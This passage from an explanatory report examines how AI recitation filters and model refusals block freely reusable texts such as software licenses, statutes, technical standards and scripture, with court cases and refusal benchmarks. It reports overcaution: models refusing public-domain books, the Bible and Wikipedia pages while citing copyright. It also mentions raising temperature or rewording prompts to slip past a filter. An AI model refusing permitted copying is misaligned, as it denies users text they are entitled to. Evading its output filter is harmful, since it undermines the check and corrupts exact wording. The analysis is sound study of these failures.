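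The test also does not show a sharp cutoff. If the risk built up steadily, with a 20 percent chance of a stop in every 1,000 characters of license text, one try at each license would produce exactly the June results about one time in seven, and MIT would fail in about one try out of five. Repeating the request for MIT 20 or 30 times would help settle the question.

It is also unclear which layer the Reddit user was testing. gentic.news quotes one of Claude's replies as "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim." The filter's stock error contains no such sentence, so this refusal came from the model. The user blamed "system reminders", which they called "overzealous regex triggers", meaning crude rules that react to certain patterns of characters. If the user is right, other software recognized the request and added an instruction to the conversation, and the model then declined.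 Some or all of the eight failures may therefore have had nothing to do with the recitation filter.

The complaints about Claude Code and Cursor, by contrast, all quote the filter's error. On their own, they show the filter blocking the GPL, the AGPL and probably Apache 2.0, while mickdarling got MIT without difficulty. That is the same pattern as in June, but here the only evidence against the copyleft explanation is one file whose license Drake never named.

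A better test would use texts for which length and copyleft predict opposite results. CC0, a public-domain dedication from Creative Commons, imposes no conditions and has about 7,000 characters. The standard notice that programmers put at the top of a GPL-licensed file has fewer than 1,000. Claude should withhold CC0 and write the GPL notice if length explains the blocking, and do the opposite if copyleft does.

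Anthropic has not explained the pattern. Its help page on the error does not mention licenses. Its statement that the blocks do not reflect a judgment about the content is at least inconsistent with deliberately targeting copyleft licenses.

### The opposite complaint in *Doe v. GitHub*

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot was leaving out license notices that they wanted it to keep. They allege in *DOE vs. Github (amended complaint)* (HackerNoon, 2023) that around its launch in mid-2021, Copilot sometimes produced license texts, attributions and copyright notices along with code, though not always the right ones. They say that by 2023 it no longer did so regularly because it had "been altered not to".

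As part of their evidence, the programmers cite GitHub's own report that Copilot had once suggested the GPL for an empty file. GitHub added that Copilot now required a minimum amount of content in a file before making suggestions, which the programmers treat as a way of withholding licenses. But that minimum stops every kind of suggestion in a nearly empty file, so it is weak evidence that GitHub was targeting licenses. It also doesn't explain why notices would disappear from files that already contain code.

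The programmers call Copilot's filter "essentially worthless" because it detects only verbatim excerpts and misses copies with small changes. Claude's users have the opposite complaint about Anthropic's filter, that it blocks too much. A filter that detects only verbatim text can block a lawful copy of the GPL and still allow a lightly edited function that may violate its license because the notice is missing.

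The programmers also point to the terms GitHub introduced for business customers in December 2022. GitHub promised to defend customers against copyright claims, up to $500,000 or a year's payments, whichever was greater, if they had switched on every filter. The programmers argue that customers would not need this promise if Copilot reproduced the notices. That argument is too strong, because some licenses require more than a notice, and copyleft terms would still apply.

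The claim that reached the appeals court rests on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. The section forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. It also forbids distributing copies knowing that the information was removed without permission. In both cases, the defendant must have had reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement. The two sides disagreed about whether Copilot "removes" a notice when it reproduces someone's function without the notice that appeared above the original.

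Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in Northern California dismissed the claim in June 2024 because the programmers had alleged only near-identical copies of their code. On appeal, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025) argued for the programmers in *Appellants' Opening Brief* that requiring identical copies would let wrongdoers remove notices freely as long as they made one cosmetic change to the work.

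OpenAI (2025) called this a straw man. It argued that someone who writes a similar work without the original author's notice has omitted the notice but not removed it, because the new work never had one, and that this would be true even if the new work infringed copyright. OpenAI also warned that a broad reading would let owners avoid the ordinary rules on infringement, since the DMCA provides for penalties of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and does not require owners to register their copyright first.

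The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. Writing for a three-judge panel, Miller accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of harm to bring the claim. But section 1202(b) covers only removing or altering notices in a copy of an existing work, and by the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices.

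Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had filed a brief supporting GitHub. In its commentary, *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA acknowledges that the ruling is not a blanket defense, because a close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The commentary's headline, which says the court "saves AI Training", overstates the ruling, because the judges did not consider the programmers' argument that the companies removed notices while training the models. The programmers had forfeited that argument.

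Under this ruling, AI companies in the Ninth Circuit do not violate section 1202(b) merely because an assistant writes code that resembles someone's work and omits the license notice. The ruling does not excuse anyone from following the license conditions. The programmers' two breach of contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain with the district court.

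## What happens with laws, public records and technical standards?

Anyone may copy most laws because nobody owns them. Some governments do own their laws but let everyone copy them, as the owners of software license texts do. Whether a text is under copyright depends on who wrote it, so a publisher's notes can be under copyright even when anyone may copy the statute printed above them. Technical standards are the hardest case, because private organizations write them and governments then make them binding.

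### Laws and government works in the United States

Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, works that federal officers and employees prepare as part of their official duties have no copyright. This applies regardless of the employee's rank or the document's legal force, so it covers a government chemist's laboratory report as well as acts of Congress and federal judges' opinions.

Anyone may copy state laws because of an older and narrower rule, the government edicts doctrine. In *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges and legislators cannot be the "authors" of what they write in those roles. Copyright initially belongs to an author, so a text without one has no copyright. Chief Justice John Roberts described the principle behind the rule as "no one can own the law". Courts presume that citizens know the law, so citizens need free access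 to it.

The dispute was over the annotations that Georgia's official code prints under each statute, including summaries of court decisions and lists of law review articles. The legal publisher LexisNexis wrote the annotations under contract for a state commission made up mostly of legislators. When Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, posted the whole code, the commission sued over the annotations but not the statutes.

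Georgia argued that only text with the force of law should be free to copy. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, noting that a judge's dissent has no legal force either and has long been free to copy. Under its ruling, anyone may copy a text that a judge or legislator wrote as part of the job. The commission was an arm of the legislature, and copyright law treated it as the author because it had hired LexisNexis to do the writing.

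States can still own most of what their other employees write, such as the publications of universities and tourism offices. But Roberts cites a 2000 study that found many states also claimed copyright in their statutes and regulations, although the doctrine plainly rules this out for statutes. A copyright notice on a state's code is therefore poor evidence that anyone owns the law in it.

| Text | Who wrote it | Can it be under US copyright? |
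|---|---|---|
| State statute, bill or committee report | Legislators | No |
| Court opinion, including a dissent | Judges | No |
| Georgia's official annotations | LexisNexis, for an arm of the legislature | No |
| Federal agency's report | Federal employees | No |
| State tourism office's brochure | State employees who cannot make law | Yes |
| Publisher's own notes to a statute | A private company | Yes |

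### When the notes belong to someone

The government edicts doctrine does not apply to works by people who have no power to make law. In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld a court reporter's copyright in the headnotes (short statements of points of law that appear above an opinion) and tables of contents he had written, even though anyone could copy the opinions they accompanied.

The same distinction decided a recent case about AI. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It could draw on about ten million opinions, all free. To train the system, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages labeled by how well they answered it. The memo writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence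 Inc*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held on September 29, 2026 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

The case was about copying for training, and ROSS's product never generated text. But it shows why notes are difficult for a recitation filter. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, so the same words can appear in both a protected headnote and the free opinion below it. The trial judge dealt with this by comparing the question in ROSS's memo with both the headnote and the opinion. An expert for ROSS had said the questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes. For 2,243 of those, the judge found that the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

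A filter that matches text to Westlaw would also need to compare that text with the court's opinion. If the matching words appear in the opinion, the user may copy them.

### Other countries' laws

No international rule makes laws free to copy. Article 2(4) of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets each member country decide whether copyright protects official legislative, administrative and legal texts and their official translations.

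Section 5 of Germany's Copyright Act gives no copyright protection to laws, regulations, official decrees and notices, court decisions, or headnotes written by the court. As in the United States, a private publisher's headnotes can still be under copyright.

In the United Kingdom, the Crown holds the copyright in an Act of Parliament for 50 years from the end of the year in which the Act receives royal assent. However, the government publishes legislation under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it if they acknowledge the source. A recent British Act is therefore legally closer to the GPL than to an American statute, because its copyright owner permits copying on a condition. A filter that exempted only public-domain text would still block the British Act.

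### Standards that become law

Legislators often make a technical standard binding by naming it in a law or regulation without printing its text, a practice called incorporation by reference. Anyone subject to the law must then comply with a document that may be for sale elsewhere. A law can also incorporate a standard indirectly. Philadelphia has adopted the International Building Code, a privately written code that refers to standards from ASTM International, a nonprofit that publishes specifications for materials such as steel and aluminum. ASTM gets roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026).

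The government edicts doctrine does not settle whether such standards are free to copy, because their authors are neither judges nor legislators. American courts have mostly relied on fair use instead. Fair use is a defense that excuses some unauthorized copying after a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

Public.Resource.Org also posted hundreds of incorporated standards, and ASTM and two other standards organizations sued it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc*. In September 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the posting was fair use. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023) adds that the court might have decided differently if a for-profit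 organization had made the copies.

In April 2024 UpCodes, a for-profit startup that runs a searchable library of building codes, began posting ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial court refused, and on April 7, 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the refusal.

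The appeals court found that the first three fair use factors favored UpCodes. ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about best practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is, which it cannot do without copying the text. Standards are factual works, and they are further from the core of copyright protection once they become law. UpCodes could reasonably copy them whole because the building code incorporates them whole. The court also accepted the copying of explanatory notes and appendices because they help people comply.

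The effect on the market was less clear. The free copies could replace ASTM's own, but ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, and the court had no figure for how much ASTM earned from standards written into law. According to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM might stop developing and updating standards that protect public safety if free copies cost it enough money. The ruling is preliminary, and evidence of such losses could still change the outcome.

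The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. The objection has some merit, since an engineer looking up the required strength of a steel beam would use UpCodes' copy the same way as ASTM's. But UpCodes' behavior also fits its mission, since it posts only standards that are part of the law and replaces a version only when the law adopts a new one.

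That detail matters for AI assistants because a model that recites an ASTM standard from memory may produce the current edition, which ASTM sells and no law has adopted, or a mixture of several editions. The reasoning that protected UpCodes would be much harder to apply to either. The user's purpose matters too. Someone checking a legal duty has a better claim to fair use than someone who wants the standard without paying for it, but the text would match the index equally well in both cases.

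A block on an incorporated standard therefore does not clearly count as a wrong block, since fair use neither puts a text in the public domain nor amounts to the owner's permission. However, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has held that standards lose copyright protection when they become part of the law, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation article reposted by Currier. The court's leading case, from 2002, was about a model building code that two Texas towns had enacted as law, which is simpler than a case where a code only names a standard.

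In the EU, people may have a right to read a harmonized standard without having a right to republish it. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and authorities presume that a product that meets them also meets the matching requirements of EU law. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four such standards, mainly about toy safety, and the Commission refused. On March 5, 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the EU Court of Justice ruled that these standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them. The case was about the right to see documents that EU institutions hold, and the Court did not say that the standards have no copyright. CEN-CENELEC, speaking for two of the standards bodies, emphasized in *ECJ* (2024) that copyright in the standards was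 "not in question", though those bodies have an interest in that reading.

German law is more explicit. If a law or regulation prints text from a private standard, anyone may copy that text. If it only refers to the standard, the standard keeps its copyright, though the owner must license it to publishers on reasonable terms.

### The paragraph that internet standards ask authors to copy

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's technical standards and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. In RFC 2119, from 1997, Scott Bradner defined words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY so that engineers would know which parts of a specification were compulsory. By contrast with publishers who restrict copying, the IETF expects authors who use the words this way to copy a fixed paragraph near the beginning of their document.

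Thousands of specifications contain this paragraph. Readers recognize it at a glance, and rewording it would make them wonder whether the author meant something different. The IETF needs this text to spread, unlike ASTM, which sells its text and sues people who post it.

The current version has about 290 characters, or about 250 without spaces, well over the 150-character threshold for Copilot's public code filter. Many specifications are in public repositories on GitHub, so Copilot could withhold the paragraph from a developer who has set the filter to "Block" and is drafting a new specification. Claude is less likely to have trouble reproducing it. In the June 2026 test of software licenses, it reproduced the MIT license, which is almost four times as long.

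The paragraph has also changed. In 2017, Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 specified that words such as "MUST" have their special meaning only in capitals, and added "NOT RECOMMENDED" to the list. By then the old paragraph had been spreading for 20 years. A model that has memorized both versions could easily produce the old one, leaving readers of the new specification unsure whether a lowercase "must" is compulsory.

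### Documents from the Food and Drug Administration

In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, the developer Martin_Phee describes running into the problem with public records while using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to extract text from PDF files on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website. Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 files, including 3,000 the day before without any trouble, when "a ton" of requests began ending with the RECITATION code. The prompt had not changed for a long time. Google's software cited a patent application as the source of the matching text, although Martin_Phee was not using any patent documents.

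In another thread on Google's forum, *RECITATION stops for random generations or public info*, someone complained that a new Flash model was stopping on harmless or public-domain information. A reply described the same problem with FDA files and used almost the same phrase, "just out of the blue". The reply may well be Martin_Phee's, so the two threads should not count as independent cases of blocked FDA documents.

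The sudden start could mean that Google had changed its match index or threshold, or that the developer had reached a batch of files with different contents. Either way, the text was already in the files the developer had given the model, so the filter evidently did not exempt text the model was only copying from its input. Developers who process contracts and other legal files have run into the same code.

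A drug company may describe the same compound, dosage and trial results in a patent application and in the papers it sends to the FDA, often in the same words. That overlap could explain the patent citation, but the citation doesn't show which document came first.

Martin_Phee may be right that the FDA files and the patent application are both free of copyright, but a document on a government website is not necessarily a government work. Section 105 covers what federal employees write, and the FDA's site also carries documents by drug companies, outside contractors and members of the public. Section 105 also lets the government hold a copyright that someone else has transferred to it. Patent applications are private writing too, and US rules let applicants include a copyright notice if they allow facsimile copies of the patent document.

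Martin_Phee did not say what kind of documents the files were, so it is impossible to be sure the blocks were wrong. If FDA staff had written them, they were in the public domain. Drug labels are more complicated because manufacturers write them and the FDA approves them. Under US law, a generic drug's label must largely match the original's, so a competitor has to copy it. SmithKline, which sold Nicorette gum, sued the maker of a generic version for copying its user guide and audio tape. In 2000, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the copyright claim because drug law required the copying. Copyright could still apply if someone reprinted the same label for another purpose.

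Filters could also catch statutes. Microsoft's protected-text filter looks for news articles, so if a newspaper prints a new law in full, the law's text could enter the index along with the paper's reporting. The District of Columbia publishes its official legal code in a public GitHub repository, so Copilot's "Block" setting could in principle withhold the District's laws.

### Why a wrong word is worse than a block

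Google advised Martin_Phee to make the prompt as unusual as possible and raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. This may well get past the filter, but it makes the output differ from the original, and someone extracting an official document wants the exact text.

Raising the temperature can add many errors to a copied statute. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model copying a statute gives the correct next token a probability of 99.99 percent and a single wrong token the remaining 0.01 percent. At a temperature of 1, it would make about one mistake in every 10,000 tokens. At 2, the software takes the square root of each probability, and the odds against the wrong token fall from about 10,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1. The model would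 then make about ten mistakes in a passage of 1,000 tokens.

Under memorization-free decoding, models often changed punctuation, among other things, and even a comma can matter in a statute. Maine's overtime law once exempted workers engaged in a list of activities that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain foods. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy, who delivered food but did not pack it, argued that the phrase covered only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution, so they were owed overtime. A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution a separate exempt activity and badly weakened their case, but the law had none. A federal appeals court sided with the drivers in 2017, and the company later settled for $5 million.

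If a developer offers software under an altered license, the altered terms may still be the ones users received, but an altered statute has no legal force. Courts will apply the official wording even to someone who had no reason to suspect a mistake. A filter that blocks the text instead of altering it doesn't mislead anyone about the law.

A model can also recite a statute perfectly but give an outdated version, because legislators keep amending statutes after its training ends. The old wording may be repeated far more often in the training data if it has had decades to spread and its replacement only months. Maine has since rewritten its list with semicolons, but news stories and legal commentary about the case quote the old version. A model could therefore recite the repealed text more reliably than the law now in force.

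Even the current text of a law can mislead. Roberts noted that a Georgian reading the state's free online code, which lacks the annotations, would find some laws with "no hint" that the Georgia Supreme Court has held important parts of them unconstitutional. One of them makes broad categories of consensual sex a crime. A model that recited those statutes word for word would also leave out the court's rulings.

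The latest edition of a technical standard may be the wrong one to use. A builder working under the 2018 International Building Code needs the editions of ASTM standards that the code incorporates, even where ASTM has since replaced them.

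## What happens with scripture, where old texts have new translations?

Scripture also comes in many editions, and whether the text is free to copy can depend on which one a model recites. The Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek originals of the Bible are thousands of years old and in the public domain, but most people read a translation. API.Bible's *Why do we need to license some Bible translations?* explains that a modern translation is a derivative work, a new work based on an older one, with its own copyright. A user who asks for "Genesis 2" without naming a translation could get a public-domain text or a copyrighted one.

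OpenAI counts about 70 million questions about religion a week in ChatGPT, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Of these, 45 percent concern Islam and 34 percent Christianity. Most of the questions probably don't require quoting a long passage.

### Bible translations and their limits

The King James Version (KJV), from 1611, is in the public domain in most countries, but not in the United Kingdom, where the Crown controls its printing under a royal prerogative that is older than copyright law and has no end date. It is unclear whether that right covers a chatbot's answer. The American Standard Version (ASV), from 1901, is also free to copy.

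Most popular modern translations are copyrighted, but their owners let people quote a certain amount without asking. Biblica's *Permissions* sets the terms for the New International Version (NIV), and Crossway's *Guide to Permissions* does so for the English Standard Version (ESV). The Lockman Foundation's *Permission To Quote The LSB* covers the Legacy Standard Bible (LSB) and has separate terms for AI systems.

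| Translation | Most verses allowed | Share of the new work | Whole books of the Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KJV, outside the UK | No limit | No limit | Yes |
| ASV | No limit | No limit | Yes |
| NIV | 500 | Under 25 percent | No |
| ESV | 500 | Under 25 percent | No more than half of any book |
| LSB, general terms | 1,000 | Up to 50 percent | No |
| LSB, answers from AI systems | 1,000 per answer | Up to 100 percent | No |

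The NIV and ESV limits make sense for a book or a church bulletin but are hard to apply to a chatbot. If each answer counts as a separate work, an answer quoting all 25 verses of Genesis 2 would be well under the 500-verse limit but would break the 25 percent rule, because the verses would make up nearly all of the answer. If the whole service counts as one work, the 25 percent rule is no longer a problem but the 500-verse limit is. Biblica applies its limits to a media platform as a whole, not to each post. If ChatGPT quoted one NIV verse in one of every hundred answers to questions about Christianity, it would reach 500 verses in about 21 minutes.

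Other conditions depend on facts that a filter can't detect. Crossway forbids quoting the ESV in anything published under a Creative Commons license, a standard license that lets the public reuse a work on stated conditions. A user may therefore put an ESV verse in an ordinary blog post but not in a Wikipedia article. Biblica offers a quick, royalty-free license to noncommercial apps and websites, but only if they have no AI features.

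Lockman's terms are much easier for a chatbot to meet. Lockman names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and asks them to mark each quotation "(LSB)". An assistant may quote all 25 verses of Genesis 2, but not all 25 verses of the Letter of Jude, because Jude is a complete book. The LSB is under copyright, but a filter would be wrong to block a properly marked chapter of it, just as it would be wrong to block the GPL.

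Publishers' limits on quoting also differ from the law's. The Other Cheek's *Bible Publishers*, an opinion piece, argues that publishers permit little more than fair use already does, and sometimes less. That may well be true of short quotations.

### The Quran and the texts on Sefaria

The Arabic text of the Quran dates from the seventh century, and nobody owns its words, but digital copies still come with terms. Tanzil, which publishes a carefully checked Arabic text, allows verbatim copies if they name the source and link to it. It forbids changes, in almost the same words as the GPL. Yet Tanzil also puts the text under a Creative Commons license that normally allows changes, and it is doubtful that anyone can own much in an accurate transcription of an ancient book. An assistant that recites the text exactly and credits Tanzil with a link doesn't have to settle whether changes are allowed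 or how much Tanzil owns.

According to its *Copyright* page, the King Fahd Qur'an Printing Complex, the Saudi state printer, offers its edition of the Quran free for personal, business and publishing use, including in software. Within Saudi Arabia, however, royal decrees allow only the Complex to print the Quran, much as the British Crown controls the printing of the King James Version.

Some English translations of the Quran are free to copy, while others are tightly restricted. Marmaduke Pickthall's 1930 translation entered the public domain in the United States in January 2026. Al-Furqaan Foundation, which controls Mustafa Khattab's *The Clear Quran*, requires written consent to reproduce even one verse, except that US nonprofits may use up to 10 percent for education. Tanzil announced in 2013 that another translator, Itani, had released an English version under a Creative Commons license.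 That version's official website is also called Clear Quran, so anyone compiling a list of permitted texts by title could easily confuse the two. Tanzil also distributes a collection of translations, which is only for noncommercial use according to OPUS, a library of translated texts for language research.

Sefaria's *How to Find and Understand Licensing or Copyright Information* explains that each version of a text in Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, has its own license. The classical texts are in the public domain. Anyone who uses Sefaria's own translations must give credit, and anyone who adapts them must share the result on the same terms. The 2023 translation of Exodus from JPS, a Jewish publisher, is free only for noncommercial use, which may exclude a chatbot that charges a subscription. Some texts carry an ordinary copyright notice. Sefaria's *Copyright and Data Use*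 warns that Sefaria hasn't verified the status of texts with no notice.

### One verse in four translations

The NIV begins, "In the beginning God created the heavens and the earth." The ASV has the same sentence, including the punctuation. The ESV adds a comma, and the KJV has "heaven" instead of "heavens". If a model writes the NIV's version, software can't tell from the words whether they came from the protected NIV or the free ASV. The source makes no legal difference, because copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added, and this sentence was in print by 1901.

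The next word is "And" in the ASV, "The" in the ESV and "Now" in the NIV. The KJV also has "And", but its earlier "heaven" already distinguishes it. Anyone who starts at the beginning of Genesis therefore needs 11 words to tell the four apart.

But a filter's window can start anywhere, and some later overlaps are longer. The table shows the longest run of words that each free translation shares with each protected one in the first five verses of Genesis, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

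| | ESV (protected) | NIV (protected) |
|---|---|---|
| KJV (free outside the UK) | 19 words | 13 words |
| ASV (free) | 19 words | 19 words |

The KJV and ESV have the same wording from near the end of verse 2 to the start of verse 4. The ASV shares that run with the ESV, and it shares another run, in verse 5, with both modern versions. No shared run is longer than 19 words, so any 20 consecutive words from these verses are enough to tell a free translation from a protected one, though other passages may take more.

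A filter with a shorter window can match text from one translation to another. If a model outputs these five verses exactly as they appear in the KJV, the 89-word passage contains 80 ten-word windows, 15 of which also occur in the ESV. A filter that uses ten-word windows and stops at the first hit would therefore block the KJV text, published in 1611, if its index contained the ESV, published in 2001, but not the KJV. A 20-word window would produce no hits. GitHub's 150-character window wouldn't either, since the longest shared run is only about 100 characters.

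An index built from the web would almost certainly contain the KJV too, so the filter would block that translation even with a longer window.

The translations overlap partly because each group of revisers kept much of the familiar wording. Crossway describes the ESV as an adaptation of the Revised Standard Version, which revised the ASV, itself a descendant of the KJV. The NIV's translators worked afresh from the original languages, but their text still matches the ASV for 19 words in a row.

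### What users have reported

The clearest report of a filter blocking a religious text involves a translation. In *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?*, a developer describes asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate a Hebrew passage by an ancient rabbi. Google's service returned the RECITATION code and no text. It rated every safety risk as negligible and cited a page on Sefaria that shows four verses of 2 Samuel 24 alongside Midrash, the classical rabbinic commentary. The citation covered about 1,850 characters, or some 300 words if the output was in English.

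The developer found it absurd to restrict the words of a rabbi who died 2,000 years ago. The block may have been wrong, but the age of the Hebrew doesn't prove it, because the filter checks the output, which was to be a translation. The developer also mentions that the Sefaria page translates part of the same passage. The model may have been reproducing that translation from memory, or its own may have come out very close. The citation doesn't show which of the page's versions matched, so we can't tell whether the text was in the public domain, under a Creative Commons license or fully protected.

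Someone who replied had tried the passage on two models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 3,000 tokens, while a version of 1.5 Flash was cut off. That suggests the block was repeatable and depended on the model as well as the text.

Another post about Gemini, *Gemini Pro API*, describes a block that looks similar but has a different cause. A developer building a reference tool for the Bible and Talmud asked about Moses, his wife, his son and circumcision. The service rejected the prompt with the code OTHER before the model had written anything, so a recitation filter had no output to match.

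In ChatGPT's best-known case, the model refused to read out a chapter of the Bible. A video that spread in March 2026 showed the voice version reading Genesis 1 and 3 but not Genesis 2, and some viewers concluded that OpenAI was censoring a chapter about the creation of man and woman. Giatti (2026), in *No, ChatGPT isn't refusing to read Genesis 2 because of its content*, reports a test by The Christian Post in which the chatbot answered, "I can't read the entire chapter word for word due to copyright restrictions", and offered a summary. It also declined every other passage unless the tester asked for the King James Version.

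The test makes censorship of Genesis 2 unlikely, but it doesn't fully explain the video. A copyright rule should have stopped chapters 1 and 3 as well, and the chatbot in the video cited its "guidelines" without mentioning copyright. The refusal in the test was also broader than the law requires, because the chatbot treated "the Bible" as a copyrighted work. It could have read from the KJV without being told to, or asked which translation the user wanted.

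This thin record contains only one filter block, which one other person reproduced and which may have been correct. None of these reports involves Claude or the Quran. The complaint in *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025) is that Gemini makes things up about it, which is a model error, not a block.

### Why a paraphrase won't do

ChatGPT's offer to summarize the chapter would satisfy someone who wanted the story, but it is little use to a reader who is preparing to recite a passage in worship or who believes the words themselves are sacred. Muslims recite the Quran in Arabic when they pray and commonly regard a translation as an account of its meaning, not as the Quran itself. Under Jewish law, a Torah scroll missing a single letter is unfit for public reading. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) connects AI misquotation with the command in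 Deuteronomy 4:2 not to add to God's word.

One wrong letter can change the meaning of a verse. Tanzil's founders started the project after they searched Google in 2007 for verse 68:38 of the Quran and found that the first result had an extra letter in the last word, which changed "you choose" to "they choose". The wrong form is a real word, used correctly in verse 56:20, so a spelling checker or a casual reader might miss the error.

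Language models make such mistakes even when no filter interferes. Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, told Premier Christian News that the best model misquotes scripture at least 15 percent of the time, even in the most popular translations, and that some models misquote it as much as 60 percent of the time. Shared wording may be part of the reason. The ASV and the NIV open Genesis with the same ten words, so a model can begin in one and continue in the other.

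Gruenewald worries that small errors will build up over the years until they affect how whole generations understand the Bible. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report on an interview with him, YouVersion is working with AI companies on tests of how accurately models quote the Bible. Rewording a passage or raising the temperature to get past a filter would add to these errors.

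Rewording a translation can also put it outside the owner's permission. Crossway requires audio quotations of the ESV to follow the current text exactly, and Biblica forbids any paraphrase of its translations in song lyrics. A songwriter with Biblica's permission to use a psalm from the NIV could no longer rely on that permission if the assistant changed a few words to get past a filter.

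## How often are free texts blocked, and why do companies accept it?

The complaints about licenses, FDA files and scripture come from people who hit a block, so they can't show how common blocks are. Measuring that requires a wrong-block rate, which is the percentage of times the filter stops a model when it starts to output freely reusable text. No vendor appears to publish one.

GitHub's older estimate that about 1 percent of Copilot's suggestions matched code in its training data counts free and protected code together. It is also a share of all suggestions, most of which were never going to match anything. If one request in 10,000 were for a license, a filter could block every license and still affect only 0.01 percent of outputs.

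### Refusals of old books and Wikipedia pages

The closest published measurements to a wrong-block rate mostly count model refusals. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 100 best-selling books that are out of copyright in most countries and 100 well-known poems that nobody owns. The comparison set was 50 protected books and the lyrics of 100 hit songs. Some prompts asked for a work by title and author, and others gave its first 50 words for the model to continue. The table shows how often four of the models refused, averaged over both kinds of prompt.

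| Model | Free books | Protected books | Free poems | Protected lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 0% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 10% | 3.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 49% | 1.5% | 58.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused free and protected books equally often. In one example, Claude 3 declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, saying that would copy "copyrighted material". GPT-4o distinguished the two groups much better, though it refused only about half of the requests for protected books. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused some free books and no protected ones, so copyright status probably didn't trigger its refusals.

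These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about filters. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize", so they would not have counted answers that a filter cut off, which would have contained no apology. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that users got the text. Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused only 1 percent of the requests for free books, but GPT-4o's longest matches with the originals were on average nearly 17 times as long as Mistral's.

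The closest recent successor, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), measures the opposite mistake. It gave AI agents commercial jobs, such as building a website or designing merchandise, and a choice between public-domain and copyrighted material. The agents sometimes chose the copyrighted material. The benchmark does not test whether an agent can reproduce a free text when someone asks for it.

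*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refuse to repeat Wikipedia pages, which anyone may copy. The study was about which topics models avoid, not about copyright. It used 3,121 pages on 421 social issues and sent each page to the models after the words "repeat after me:". GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese translation.

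Some of the GPT models' refusals mentioned copyright. In one, the model declined to repeat a page "due to its length and copyright policies". Dai and colleagues call such refusals overly cautious, because Wikipedia's licenses explicitly allow copying with attribution. The model would also only have been repeating text the user had supplied.

The researchers give no separate rate for copyright refusals, but these can't outnumber total refusals, so there were at most about 120 pages refused over copyright on GPT-4.1 and 37 on GPT-5. Leaving out the refusals that mentioned length, about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's, would not give a better estimate, because some replies cited both length and copyright. The stated reasons are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 refused one page as too long, yet the records show it repeating longer pages more than 380 times.

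A single try can also mislead. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular checks, but it refused 75 times when the researchers sent the page another 100 times.

### A 25-word limit and a Michael Jackson song

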